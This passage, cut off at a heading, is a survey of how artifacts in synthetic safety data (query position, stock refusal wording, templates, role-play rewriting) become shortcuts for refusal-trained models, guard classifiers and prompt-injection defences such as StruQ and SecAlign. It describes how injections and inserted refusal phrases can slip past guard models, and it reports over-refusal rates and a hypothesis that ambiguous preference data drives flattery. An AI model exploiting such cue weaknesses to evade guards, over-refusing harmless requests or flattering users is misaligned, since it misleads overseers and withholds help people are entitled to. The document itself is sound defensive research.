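# Shortcut learning from artifacts in synthetic safety training data

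## How synthetic safety data is made

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, ignore instructions hidden in documents, and flag unsafe text. Much of the material for this training is synthetic safety data, meaning examples of safe behaviour generated or assembled by a program or another model rather than taken from real use.

If harmful and harmless requests come from different procedures, a feature those procedures produce, such as the length of the text or the position of the question in it, may predict the label as accurately as harm does. A construction artifact is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was made and has nothing to do with what the labels are meant to mark. The surface feature involved is called a cue. A model that decides by the cue has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on data made the same way but fails when the cue no longer predicts the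 label.

### The kinds of training involved

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that can already continue text and trains it further to reproduce given example responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the prompt, the y's are the tokens (words or word fragments) of the target response, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to each token. The loss falls as the model assigns the target response a higher probability. The formula has no term for harm, so using any feature of x that helps predict the response will lower the loss.

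Refusal training applies this method to harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimates, based on earlier work, that including refusals in about 5% of the examples is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Training on refusals alone makes models refuse harmless requests too, which is known as over-refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that, of five models trained only on refusals, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within thirty. The usual remedy is to mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so developers need a source for both harmful and harmless requests.

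Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and about 27,000 of the 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Other models wrote many of the answers; the *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes replacing older completions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used SORRY-Bench, a test made of harmful requests, to evaluate the 7-billion-parameter version at different stages of training. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. The Instruct version's rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during preference training, and was 3.9% after a final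 stage of reinforcement learning. The stages differ in their data as well as their method, so the method alone may not explain these changes.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so that an operator can filter a chat model's inputs and outputs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models trained on 1.19 million samples, some with human annotations and some synthetic.

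In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that the model was only meant to read as data, and the model carries it out. Developers usually make training data against these attacks by planting such instructions in ordinary documents.

### Why developers do not simply collect the data

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Twenty-six expand human-written templates. Of the 102 published from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of prompts or questions written by a language model. Very few of the 144 contain natural conversations with users. Most are meant for testing models rather than training them, so these figures describe how the field usually makes safety data more than what any one training mix contains.

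*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists the obstacles to collecting safety data in languages other than English. Native speakers are expensive and slow to recruit for such sensitive work. Human attackers write the best test prompts but rarely cover small languages, and machine translation misses the local context. Generating the data is also difficult because a well-aligned model may refuse to write harmful text, or even to translate it, so developers use models that don't refuse. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, used an uncensored model to write its guard training data.

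Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones. WildGuardMix, a guard-model dataset from 2024, is one of the three safety sources in Olmo 3. It also went into the guard model that *Opir* (2026) describes, and it supplied the training seeds for the multilingual corpus by Neuwinger and colleagues. Any artifact in WildGuardMix could have spread to all three.

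### Filling templates and prompting from a taxonomy

Templated data is made by filling slots in a fixed pattern of text. To build their corpus, MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues start with harmful English prompts, or seeds. A generator model replaces each word or phrase that makes a seed harmful with a typed slot such as "illicit substance", and a second model checks the template. The generator then translates the text around the slots, and the second model checks the translation. Finally, the generator fills the slots, sometimes with harmful terms and sometimes with harmless ones. Three wordings with five fillings each give up to 15 harmful variants per seed and language. The 2,500 seeds produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

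In MSafeTemp, the harmful and harmless versions share a sentence template, so the template alone does not reveal the label. A simpler pipeline that filled its templates only with harmful terms would link each sentence pattern to refusal. The two classes in MSafeTemp differ in the terms that fill the slots, but the labels based on those terms are less reliable than the design suggests. Human raters endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones.

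Instead of filling in templates, developers can ask a language model to write the prompts. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM produced contrasting prompts this way for its guard models. For the harmless class, the researchers took ten categories of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, including homonyms, figures of speech and historical events. They asked two Mixtral models for five new requests at a time in each category, with examples such as how to smash a ball in tennis. For the harmful class, they drew up a taxonomy of harm with four broad categories, 13 subcategories and specific topics under each. For each topic, they used a different prompt to ask the same models for five requests that a language model should refuse, made as specific and realistic as possible.

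Because of the harmless prompts, an alarming word alone doesn't determine the label. But each class has its own generating prompt, and only the harmful one demands specificity, so length, detail or a typical opening could come to match the label. Style could too, because Padhi and colleagues used 24 strategies to rewrite harmful prompts as jailbreaks (disguised requests meant to get past a model's safeguards), and their recipe describes no such rewriting for the harmless prompts. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, rewrote both classes when they built WildGuardMix, so an elaborate role-play in that dataset may contain a harmless question too. For Granite Guardian, the imbalance is a possibility inferred from the recipe, not a measured fact, and the human-annotated data in the training mix may dilute it.

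Qwen3Guard's training data includes prompts generated around keywords for each type of harm, such as "TNT" for explosives. On their own, these prompts would tie the keywords to the unsafe label. The data also includes pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the model from associating "how to make" with either label. That pair doesn't keep the model from associating "bomb" with the unsafe label, because it has no harmless question about bombs.

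Target responses can also be templated. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) pairs every harmful query with one of 20 stock refusals, picked at random. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which the assistant refuses, always under the same five guidelines: acknowledge the request, state the inability to help, explain why, offer an alternative where appropriate, and stay respectful. In refusal training, this uniformity affects only what the model writes. But if the same responses later serve as inputs to a guard model, it can use their stock wording as a cue for classifying them.

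### Stitching a query to other text

Long inputs are scarce in safety data, so developers make them by joining separate pieces, such as a retrieved document and a harmful question. The result is stitched data, and the text around the query is filler. Huang, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University built a training set of this kind in *LongSafety* (2024). It has 17,000 samples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe response as the target. They used three pipelines, which differ in how much of the context is harmful.

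Five of the set's eight tasks pair a harmless context with a risky question. For these, the builders mostly start from existing questions and look for text to go with them. In one task, a model extracts keywords from the question, a search fetches the matching Wikipedia introductions, and the pipeline joins these to the question. In another, the builders put 10 to 30 unrelated dialogues before a single safety-related one.

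For partly harmful contexts, they insert harmful statements into a longer text, varying the context length from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens and the insertion point in steps of 5% of the document. For fully harmful contexts, they join 10 to 200 harmful dialogues and end with an exchange in which the assistant responds safely.

Position is a candidate cue in the task with unrelated dialogues, because the safety-related one always comes last. It is a poor candidate in the tasks with planted statements, where the statements' depth varies by design. Every target in LongSafety is safe, however, so no cue can distinguish one label from another within the set. A correlation can arise only when a developer mixes the set with other data, as Huang and colleagues did in some experiments, using equal parts LongSafety and a general long-text dataset. In such a mixture, a stack of encyclopaedia introductions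 or an abrupt change of subject before the last question could predict a cautious answer. The law and medicine tasks weaken that link because their targets are ordinary good answers, not refusals.

Training on LongSafety raised most scores on a companion benchmark, and the samples passed a manual check. Two doctoral students examined 350 of them to see whether the context, question and answer fitted together, and their judgements agreed well (Cohen's kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But even perfect agreement on individual samples would not rule out an artifact, because artifacts are patterns that exist only across samples.

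### Letting the generator decide the label

Training a guard model to judge responses requires harmful examples, which well-aligned models seldom write. Developers commonly take the safe responses from aligned models and the harmful ones from unaligned models, as *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The Qwen team got unsafe responses from base models, which have had no safety training.

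Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, had the opposite problem of too few refusals, because their generator, an early Mistral model, complied with so many harmful requests. They prompted a second model, Gemma-2-27B, to refuse harmful requests, and added 5,200 of its responses, which make up 30% of the prompt-response pairs. They asked for a variety of responses, from flat refusals to educational answers and offers of other help. But Gemma wrote all of these responses and none of the harmful ones, so any feature of its prose, such as its usual length or common openings, could correlate with the safe label.

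Rao and colleagues reduced this risk in WildGuardMix by sending each synthetic prompt to several models with an added instruction to either refuse or comply, so that one model could supply both kinds of response. They then labelled the responses with GPT-4 and re-sorted those that didn't match the intended label. Each model's balance between the two classes therefore depends on how often it followed each instruction.

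Developers can also choose the label before generating the text. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a pipeline that requests dialogues for a chosen label, either "block" or "allow". It combines 10 user personas with 200 scenarios and requests up to 15 dialogues per label for each combination, which produced 53,333 dialogues. Both labels use every persona and scenario, so these cannot predict the label. But the pipeline has the assistant comply in every "block" dialogue, so a refusal is evidence for "allow" regardless of the rest of the text.

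### An invented example

As a simplified example, suppose a developer creates 1,000 training prompts, each combining one document with one query. In 500 of them, the query is harmful and comes after the document, and the target response is a refusal. In the other 500, the query is harmless and comes before the document, and the target response is a helpful answer. A model could correctly decide whether to refuse every prompt by checking only whether the query comes last.

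The developer sets some prompts aside before training and tests on those. The rule scores 100% again. A colleague then randomises the position, so that half of the harmful queries come first and half of the harmless ones come last. The score drops to 50% because the rule answers 250 harmful queries and refuses 250 harmless ones.

Two combinations never occurred in the original data, a harmful query in first place and a harmless query in last place. What a rule does with them had no effect on its score. Four different rules therefore fit the data perfectly:

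| Rule | Score on data from the pipeline | Score with position randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the query is harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Refuse if the query comes last | 100% | 50% |
| Refuse if it is harmful or comes last | 100% | 75% |
| Refuse only if it is harmful and comes last | 100% | 75% |

An ordinary held-out split cannot distinguish these rules, because its test prompts come from the same pipeline and lack the same two combinations. A larger test set would not help. A held-out split shows whether a model has memorised particular examples, but a model can follow the position rule without memorising any.

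Test sets are often made by the same process as the training data. Rao and colleagues split the WildGuard test set off from their synthetic data and had three people annotate each item, which corrects wrong labels but doesn't change the items' style. Neuwinger and colleagues were stricter and kept every prompt derived from a test seed out of training. Their test prompts still went through the same template procedure as the training prompts, so they had good reason to also use benchmarks built by other groups.

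### Artifact, use and harm

The claim that a dataset contains an artifact needs its own evidence, separate from other claims about shortcuts. Anyone with the data can check it by counting how often a feature appears with each label, but outsiders do not have the training data for many guard models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard as using in-house training data.

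Showing that a model uses the artifact requires testing it on a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in only one feature. If moving the query from the end to the beginning turns a refusal into an answer, the model relies on position. Counting labels is not enough, because a model trained on the 1,000 invented prompts might have learned the rule about harm instead.

Whether such reliance causes errors that matter depends on the inputs the model receives in use. An assistant that follows the position rule will refuse every harmless question if its interface always places the question after the document, and its developer will notice the same day. If the interface places the question first, the assistant will accept every harmful request, but ordinary users would see nothing wrong.

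Feng and colleagues counted labels in two guard datasets and found that, among responses to harmful prompts, those with refusal wording are almost always labeled harmless. When they inserted refusal phrases into harmful responses, guards trained on those datasets changed some verdicts from harmful to harmless. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did the same, but their training distributions are not public. The experiment therefore supports the claim that they use the cue, while its origin in their training data remains an inference. Insertion experiments also don't measure how often harmful responses contain such phrases outside a test.

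## Why training picks up surface cues

A construction artifact makes a shortcut possible, but the model won't necessarily learn it. When several rules fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on which one training reaches first and whether anything in the data later corrects it. In experiments on images and text, most of them older than today's chat models, models have often learned the rule based on a surface cue.

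### Rules that pass the usual test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts by comparing the tests that different decision rules pass. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works.

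Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between location and shape, its accuracy fell to chance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training data because the moons are smaller, and nothing in the pictures indicates that shape is the right basis for the decision.

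Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on its design as well as the data. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. Collecting more pictures from the same source would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

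### Precedents in language datasets

An early example in text comes from toxicity classifiers, which do much the same job as guard models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Their first classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of training comments containing the word were toxic, so the word predicted the label in this dataset.

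To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all harmless, that contained the over-represented identity words. They then tested the classifier on sentences made from templates and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic sentence higher than a random harmless one. The average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding 4,620 random passages instead lowered it to 0.946. The gain is small, but the comparison indicates that it came from the words in the added passages and not from the extra data.

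In 2018, two groups examined datasets for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A model should not be able to work out the answer from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of examples correctly on SNLI, a large dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of SNLI's successor, MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

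The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, one of each type for every premise. They used negation for contradictions, added a purpose for neutral sentences, and replaced specific words with general ones for entailments. Half of the neutral hypotheses had at least nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. The instructions may have contributed. They paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in the dataset. A language model that writes each class of safety data from a separate prompt could leave similar clues.

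Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether these clues helped full models, which see both sentences. The best of the three models scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The lower score is still far above chance for three labels, so the model must also have used the premise. The gap is consistent with reliance on the clues, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

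*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets. On six, they did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six, SPR, was built much like synthetic safety data, by filling general templates from existing annotations. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system. Template-generated data can therefore contain such clues too, not just data shaped by crowd workers' habits.

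A model given only the hypothesis can show that the labels leak, but a model given both sentences might still not use the leak. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test that includes sentence pairs on which particular shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. It fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The paper tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the best at the task. On the pairs where the shortcuts fail, the models mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. The sentences weren't too hard, since crowd workers scored about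 the same whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%).

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. But 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS.

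The repair didn't always carry over to sentence types missing from the added data. When the only passive sentences added were ones that don't entail their hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passives that do. It may have learned that a passive premise rules out entailment, which would be a new shortcut.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave clearer evidence about the cause in *Look at the First Sentence* by deliberately introducing an artifact. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a passage. They trained BERT on only the 28,263 questions whose answer lies in the passage's first sentence. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 37.5%, compared with 85.1% after training on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.8% on test questions answered in the first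 sentence, but 12.1% on the rest.

Questions answered in the first sentence could differ from other questions in more than the answer's position. Ko and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences within the training passages, keeping the same questions and answers. The score recovered to 81.9%, so position must have caused most of the loss. These models answer by choosing a start and an end point in the passage, so they may learn to rely on position more easily than a chat model that writes its own reply.

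### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In several of these datasets, the intended feature was available to the model and predicted the label at least as well as the cue. One explanation for the model's preference for the cue is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this idea precise by building datasets in which they controlled the simplicity of each feature, measured by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs. The simplest feature needs one piece to separate the two classes, while a more complex feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

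Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, then scrambled the features one group at a time. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data. The networks still used only the simple feature when it allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%, so they scored about 95%.

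The same thing happened with images. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero above a car for one class and a one above a truck for the other. Four standard image networks classified the pictures using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

Researchers designed all of these datasets to keep the features separate, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023). We can't count cuts to compare the simplicity of a request's harmfulness with that of, say, its position in a prompt. It seems plausible that position is simpler, but the theory doesn't establish this.

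Gradient starvation is a more specific explanation of how one feature can keep a model from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a broader analysis for cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. Under this loss, an example changes the model in proportion to the probability the model still gives to wrong answers. If the model quickly learns one feature and uses it to classify most examples correctly with high confidence, those examples then produce almost no gradient, the signal used to adjust the parameters, and the model learns little else from them.

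For two features, let s₁ be the strength of the first in the training data and z₂* the fully trained model's response to the second. The first starves the second if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger leaves the model less responsive to the second. The paper proves that this happens when the first feature is the stronger of the two and the examples link their learning. The proof covers two-class problems and networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their parameters. In one of the paper's experiments outside those conditions, shifting the training points slightly made two classes separable by horizontal position alone, and a network that had been using both coordinates then ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several common adjustments to the method did not restore its use of the vertical coordinate.

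Gradient starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is also reliable in deployment, because it keeps the model from fitting noise in the weaker features. It is harmful when the dominant feature is an artifact.

### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is simple enough to follow by hand. Let the label y be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The cue x₁ is either +3 or −3, and the harm feature x₂ is either +1 or −1. The model computes

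score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts "harmful" if the score is positive. Multiplying the score by y gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Both weights start at zero. Each step of training adds to the weights the average, over all examples, of

p · y · (x₁, x₂)

multiplied by a learning rate. Here p = 1/(1 + e^margin) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. At the start, it is 1/2 for every example.

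Suppose first that both features always match the label. Then y · (x₁, x₂) is (3, 1) for every example, so every step increases the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. After any amount of training, the weights are 3k and k for some positive number k. An ordinary example has a margin of 9k + k = 10k. If the cue has the opposite sign from the label, the margin is −9k + k = −8k. The model misclassifies that example, and further training makes the margin more negative.

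This also shows starvation. When the harm weight reaches 0.5, the margin on the training examples is 5 and p is down to 0.7%. If harm were the only feature, the margin at the same weight would be 0.5 and p would be 38%, so the examples would produce about 56 times as much further learning.

Now suppose the cue is reversed in 10% of the training examples, while the harm feature still matches every label. The average of y · (x₁, x₂) is (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, 1), or (2.4, 1). Multiplying by the initial p of 1/2 and a learning rate of 1 gives weights of (1.2, 0.5) after the first step. The reversed examples then have a margin of −3.6 + 0.5 = −3.1, so the model gets all of them wrong, even though the training data contained this evidence against the cue from the start.

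With more training, the model corrects these mistakes. The ordinary examples soon have large margins and contribute little to the updates, while the reversed ones have a p close to 1 and dominate the later steps, pushing the cue weight down and the harm weight up. At the same learning rate, the model misclassifies the reversed examples for nine steps and gets them right from the tenth. The harm weight grows without limit, while the cue weight settles at about 0.37, so the cue's share of the decision shrinks towards zero. This agrees with earlier proofs, cited by Shah and colleagues, that linear networks trained on separable data approach the widest-margin boundary, which here does not depend on the cue.

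The example shows that a model can come to rely on a cue that is no more accurate than the intended feature. Counterexamples may need time to take effect, and developers don't train safety behaviour indefinitely. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reports that blanket refusal appeared within ten to thirty steps, although steps in a large model are not comparable to steps in this calculation.

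A large language model also differs from the example in ways that could change the result. It starts from pretrained weights rather than from zero, so it may already represent harm clearly. It can build new features during training, whereas logistic regression can only reweight the two it has. Most importantly, the example assumed that the cue had size 3 and the harm feature size 1. If the sizes were swapped, the same arithmetic would favour the harm feature, so the relative sizes have to be measured in a real model.

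### Measurements on language models

Researchers have tried to measure this for 37 features of text, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Each experiment used two features that always appeared together in training. For example, the model learned to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, using labels that didn't indicate which difference mattered. When tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it sorted them by language. The researchers ran 1,326 of these experiments, covering 663 pairs of features in both possible combinations.

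One number per feature, which the researchers call its feature strength, largely summarizes the results. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will follow and how decisively, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a game. To check this, the researchers left out each pair of features in turn and estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs. These estimates correctly predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

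For probes, a feature's strength mostly depends on how far it shifts the average activations. An idealised calculation predicts that when two features conflict, the probe's margin depends on the difference between the squared sizes of their shifts. The −8 from the logistic regression follows the same rule, since 1² − 3² = −8. Fine-tuned models fit this account less well, because they reacted to some small inserted marks much more strongly than the change in activations would suggest.

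Language and unusual spelling, such as replacing letters with digits throughout, were among the strongest features. Harmfulness, lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. These results suggest that if a guard model's training data paired harmfulness with a strong surface feature, a small model would tend to learn the surface feature. Models trained to refuse one class and comply with the other also usually refused based on the feature that the classifier had preferred. On pairs with a clear winner, the agreement was +0.83 on a scale from −1 (never) to +1 (always).

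Harmfulness competed noticeably better with other features in a model with 27 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the much larger models that leading developers train. Stating the intended feature in the training prompt moved most fine-tuned models towards it. Adding counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data.

In another variation, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. The model then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of pairs. The method failed systematically when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of those failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

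These experiments deserve some caution. A human designed them and wrote the report, but AI tools carried out much of the work in between, and language models wrote most of the passages. The lead researcher thought at least one of the conclusions was more likely than not to be wrong, but put the probability that the overall picture was right at about 80%. Perfectly paired features are also an extreme case that will rarely occur in a mixed training set.

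Changing the training method doesn't reliably remove the problem. In the feature-strength experiments, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common preference-training method, produced the same winners as supervised fine-tuning on clearly separated pairs. Other researchers compared these two methods with KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. They used synthetic tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions about documents, with spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. Performance was often, but not always, worse at the higher level. The preference methods held up relatively well in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with more context. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests, so the results can't be used to rank the methods for safety training.

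Preference data can be ambiguous in the same way as labels. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* uses a deliberately simplified model in which an AI scores each possible action by its features and picks the highest-scoring one. If the preferred response in every training pair is both more honest and longer, a scoring rule that rewards only length fits the pairs perfectly. The post suggests that this kind of ambiguity contributes to chat models' known tendencies to give long answers and flatter users. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the post's model can't prove it.

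### When a cue is also evidence

Calling a cue a shortcut assumes that there is a right rule the model should have learned instead. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule in the picture experiment is "in the eye of the beholder", and people disagree much more about harmful requests than about stars and moons. Human raters rejected about a third of the "harmless" labels in the templated corpus by Neuwinger and colleagues. A surface feature may also be evidence of intent. People use elaborate role-play to disguise harmful requests, so a model may be right to become more careful when it sees one.

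The older studies faced the same difficulty. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model could reasonably use world knowledge to judge some hypotheses without the premise. They object only when it relies on statistical quirks of the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artifact does not make an individual example wrong. The word "animal" helped models predict entailment, but a dog is an animal, and deleting such examples could keep a model from learning that.

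A model can give the wrong weight to a cue that is legitimate evidence of harm. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and 20 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones use role-play. A role-play request is then harmful 31% of the time, about three times the overall rate. That may justify a closer look, but most role-play requests are still harmless. If a developer's pipeline rewrites only harmful prompts as role-play, 100% of the role-play prompts in the training data are harmful, which reflects how the pipeline works and not what users do. A model that learns this pattern will refuse all 65 role-play requests, 45 of them wrongly.

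A clear request should override surface cues such as role-play. A role-play in which a baker explains how to make bread is harmless however elaborate the story is. A counterfactual pair can test this by presenting the same request with and without the role-play. If informed reviewers would treat both versions alike and the model doesn't, the model is giving the cue too much weight. This judgement doesn't require a complete definition of harm, only agreement that the role-play is irrelevant in this case.

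If reviewers would change their verdict or disagree about it, the developer has to decide what the policy should be before the test can identify a shortcut. A feature can also be a shortcut in one task and useful evidence in another. Whether a user's question comes before or after a document has no bearing on harm, but to detect prompt injection, a model needs to know whether an instruction came from the user or from inside the document, and the instruction's position in the prompt can be useful evidence of that.

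## Position of the query or injected instruction

Research on prompt injection offers the most direct evidence that an artifact of how training data is built can produce a shortcut. One group noticed that the injected instructions in its training data always came last, so it moved about half of them, retrained the model and compared the results. Other experiments on position change only the prompts, so they provide only indirect evidence of where the cue came from.

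### How StruQ and SecAlign build their examples

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the trusted instruction and the untrusted data as one text. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed a fixed format with one field for the instruction and another for the data. Reserved markers separate the fields, and a filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data. They then trained models to follow only the instructions in the instruction field.

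The researchers started from ordinary instruction-tuning data, in which each example has an instruction, a response and sometimes some data for the instruction to work on. They left half of the examples unchanged, along with any in the other half that had no data. For each remaining example, they picked a second example at random and added its instruction and any data it had to the end of the first example's data. In half of these cases, they also put a made-up answer before the added instruction, as though the first task were already finished. The target response always answered only the original instruction.

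*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) kept this construction but switched to preference training. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that the function should determine whether a number is prime. The added text is a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the code, and the rejected response is a statement that dinosaurs are extinct. Both responses come from the two original examples, so nobody has to write new ones.

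Direct preference optimization then minimises

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the whole input, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the same model before this training, β is a constant (0.1 in SecAlign), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As in supervised fine-tuning, the model can lower the loss by using any feature of x that distinguishes the two instructions.

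SecAlign appends an injected task directly in 90% of the examples and after a made-up answer in the other 10%. It skips examples without data, so every input in the preference set ends with a task that the model should ignore.

### Rules that fit the data

The intended rule is to ignore instructions in the data field. In SecAlign's training set, however, those instructions also come at the end of the input, and they always follow another instruction. At least three rules therefore produce the preferred response every time. They differ on inputs that the training set doesn't contain:

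| Rule | Injection at the end of the data | A single instruction | A system message, then a user's request | Injection at the start of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions in the data field | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| If there are several instructions, ignore one at the end of the input | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Follow only the first message that contains instructions | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

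The main tests in the SecAlign paper covered only the first two kinds of input. SecAlign measured usefulness on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general requests with one instruction each. It measured security on the 208 requests that include data, with an injected instruction added at the end. StruQ had used the same position because it favours the attacker most. That makes it a sensible choice for measuring the worst case, but it is also where the injections appeared in training. In these tests, handwritten injections never succeeded against SecAlign, and the two chat models trained with it were as useful as before.

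One further test did vary the position, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and SEP, a benchmark with about 9,100 injected tasks. Before the defence, injections succeeded 54.7% of the time at the start of the data, 39.5% in the middle and 64.0% at the end. Afterwards, the rates were 11.0%, 3.6% and 6.5%. The rate at the start fell to about a fifth of its original value, and the rate at the end to about a tenth. The defence therefore also worked at other positions, though less well at the start. If the model had relied only on the end position, injections at the start would have succeeded about as often as before.

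These tests did not measure what happens to a legitimate instruction at the end of an input. Chen and colleagues listed this gap among SecAlign's limitations, saying they were unsure how useful the model would be with several benign instructions because their tests had only one. They also suggested varying the position of injections during training, though their aim was to improve security.

### Moving half of the injections

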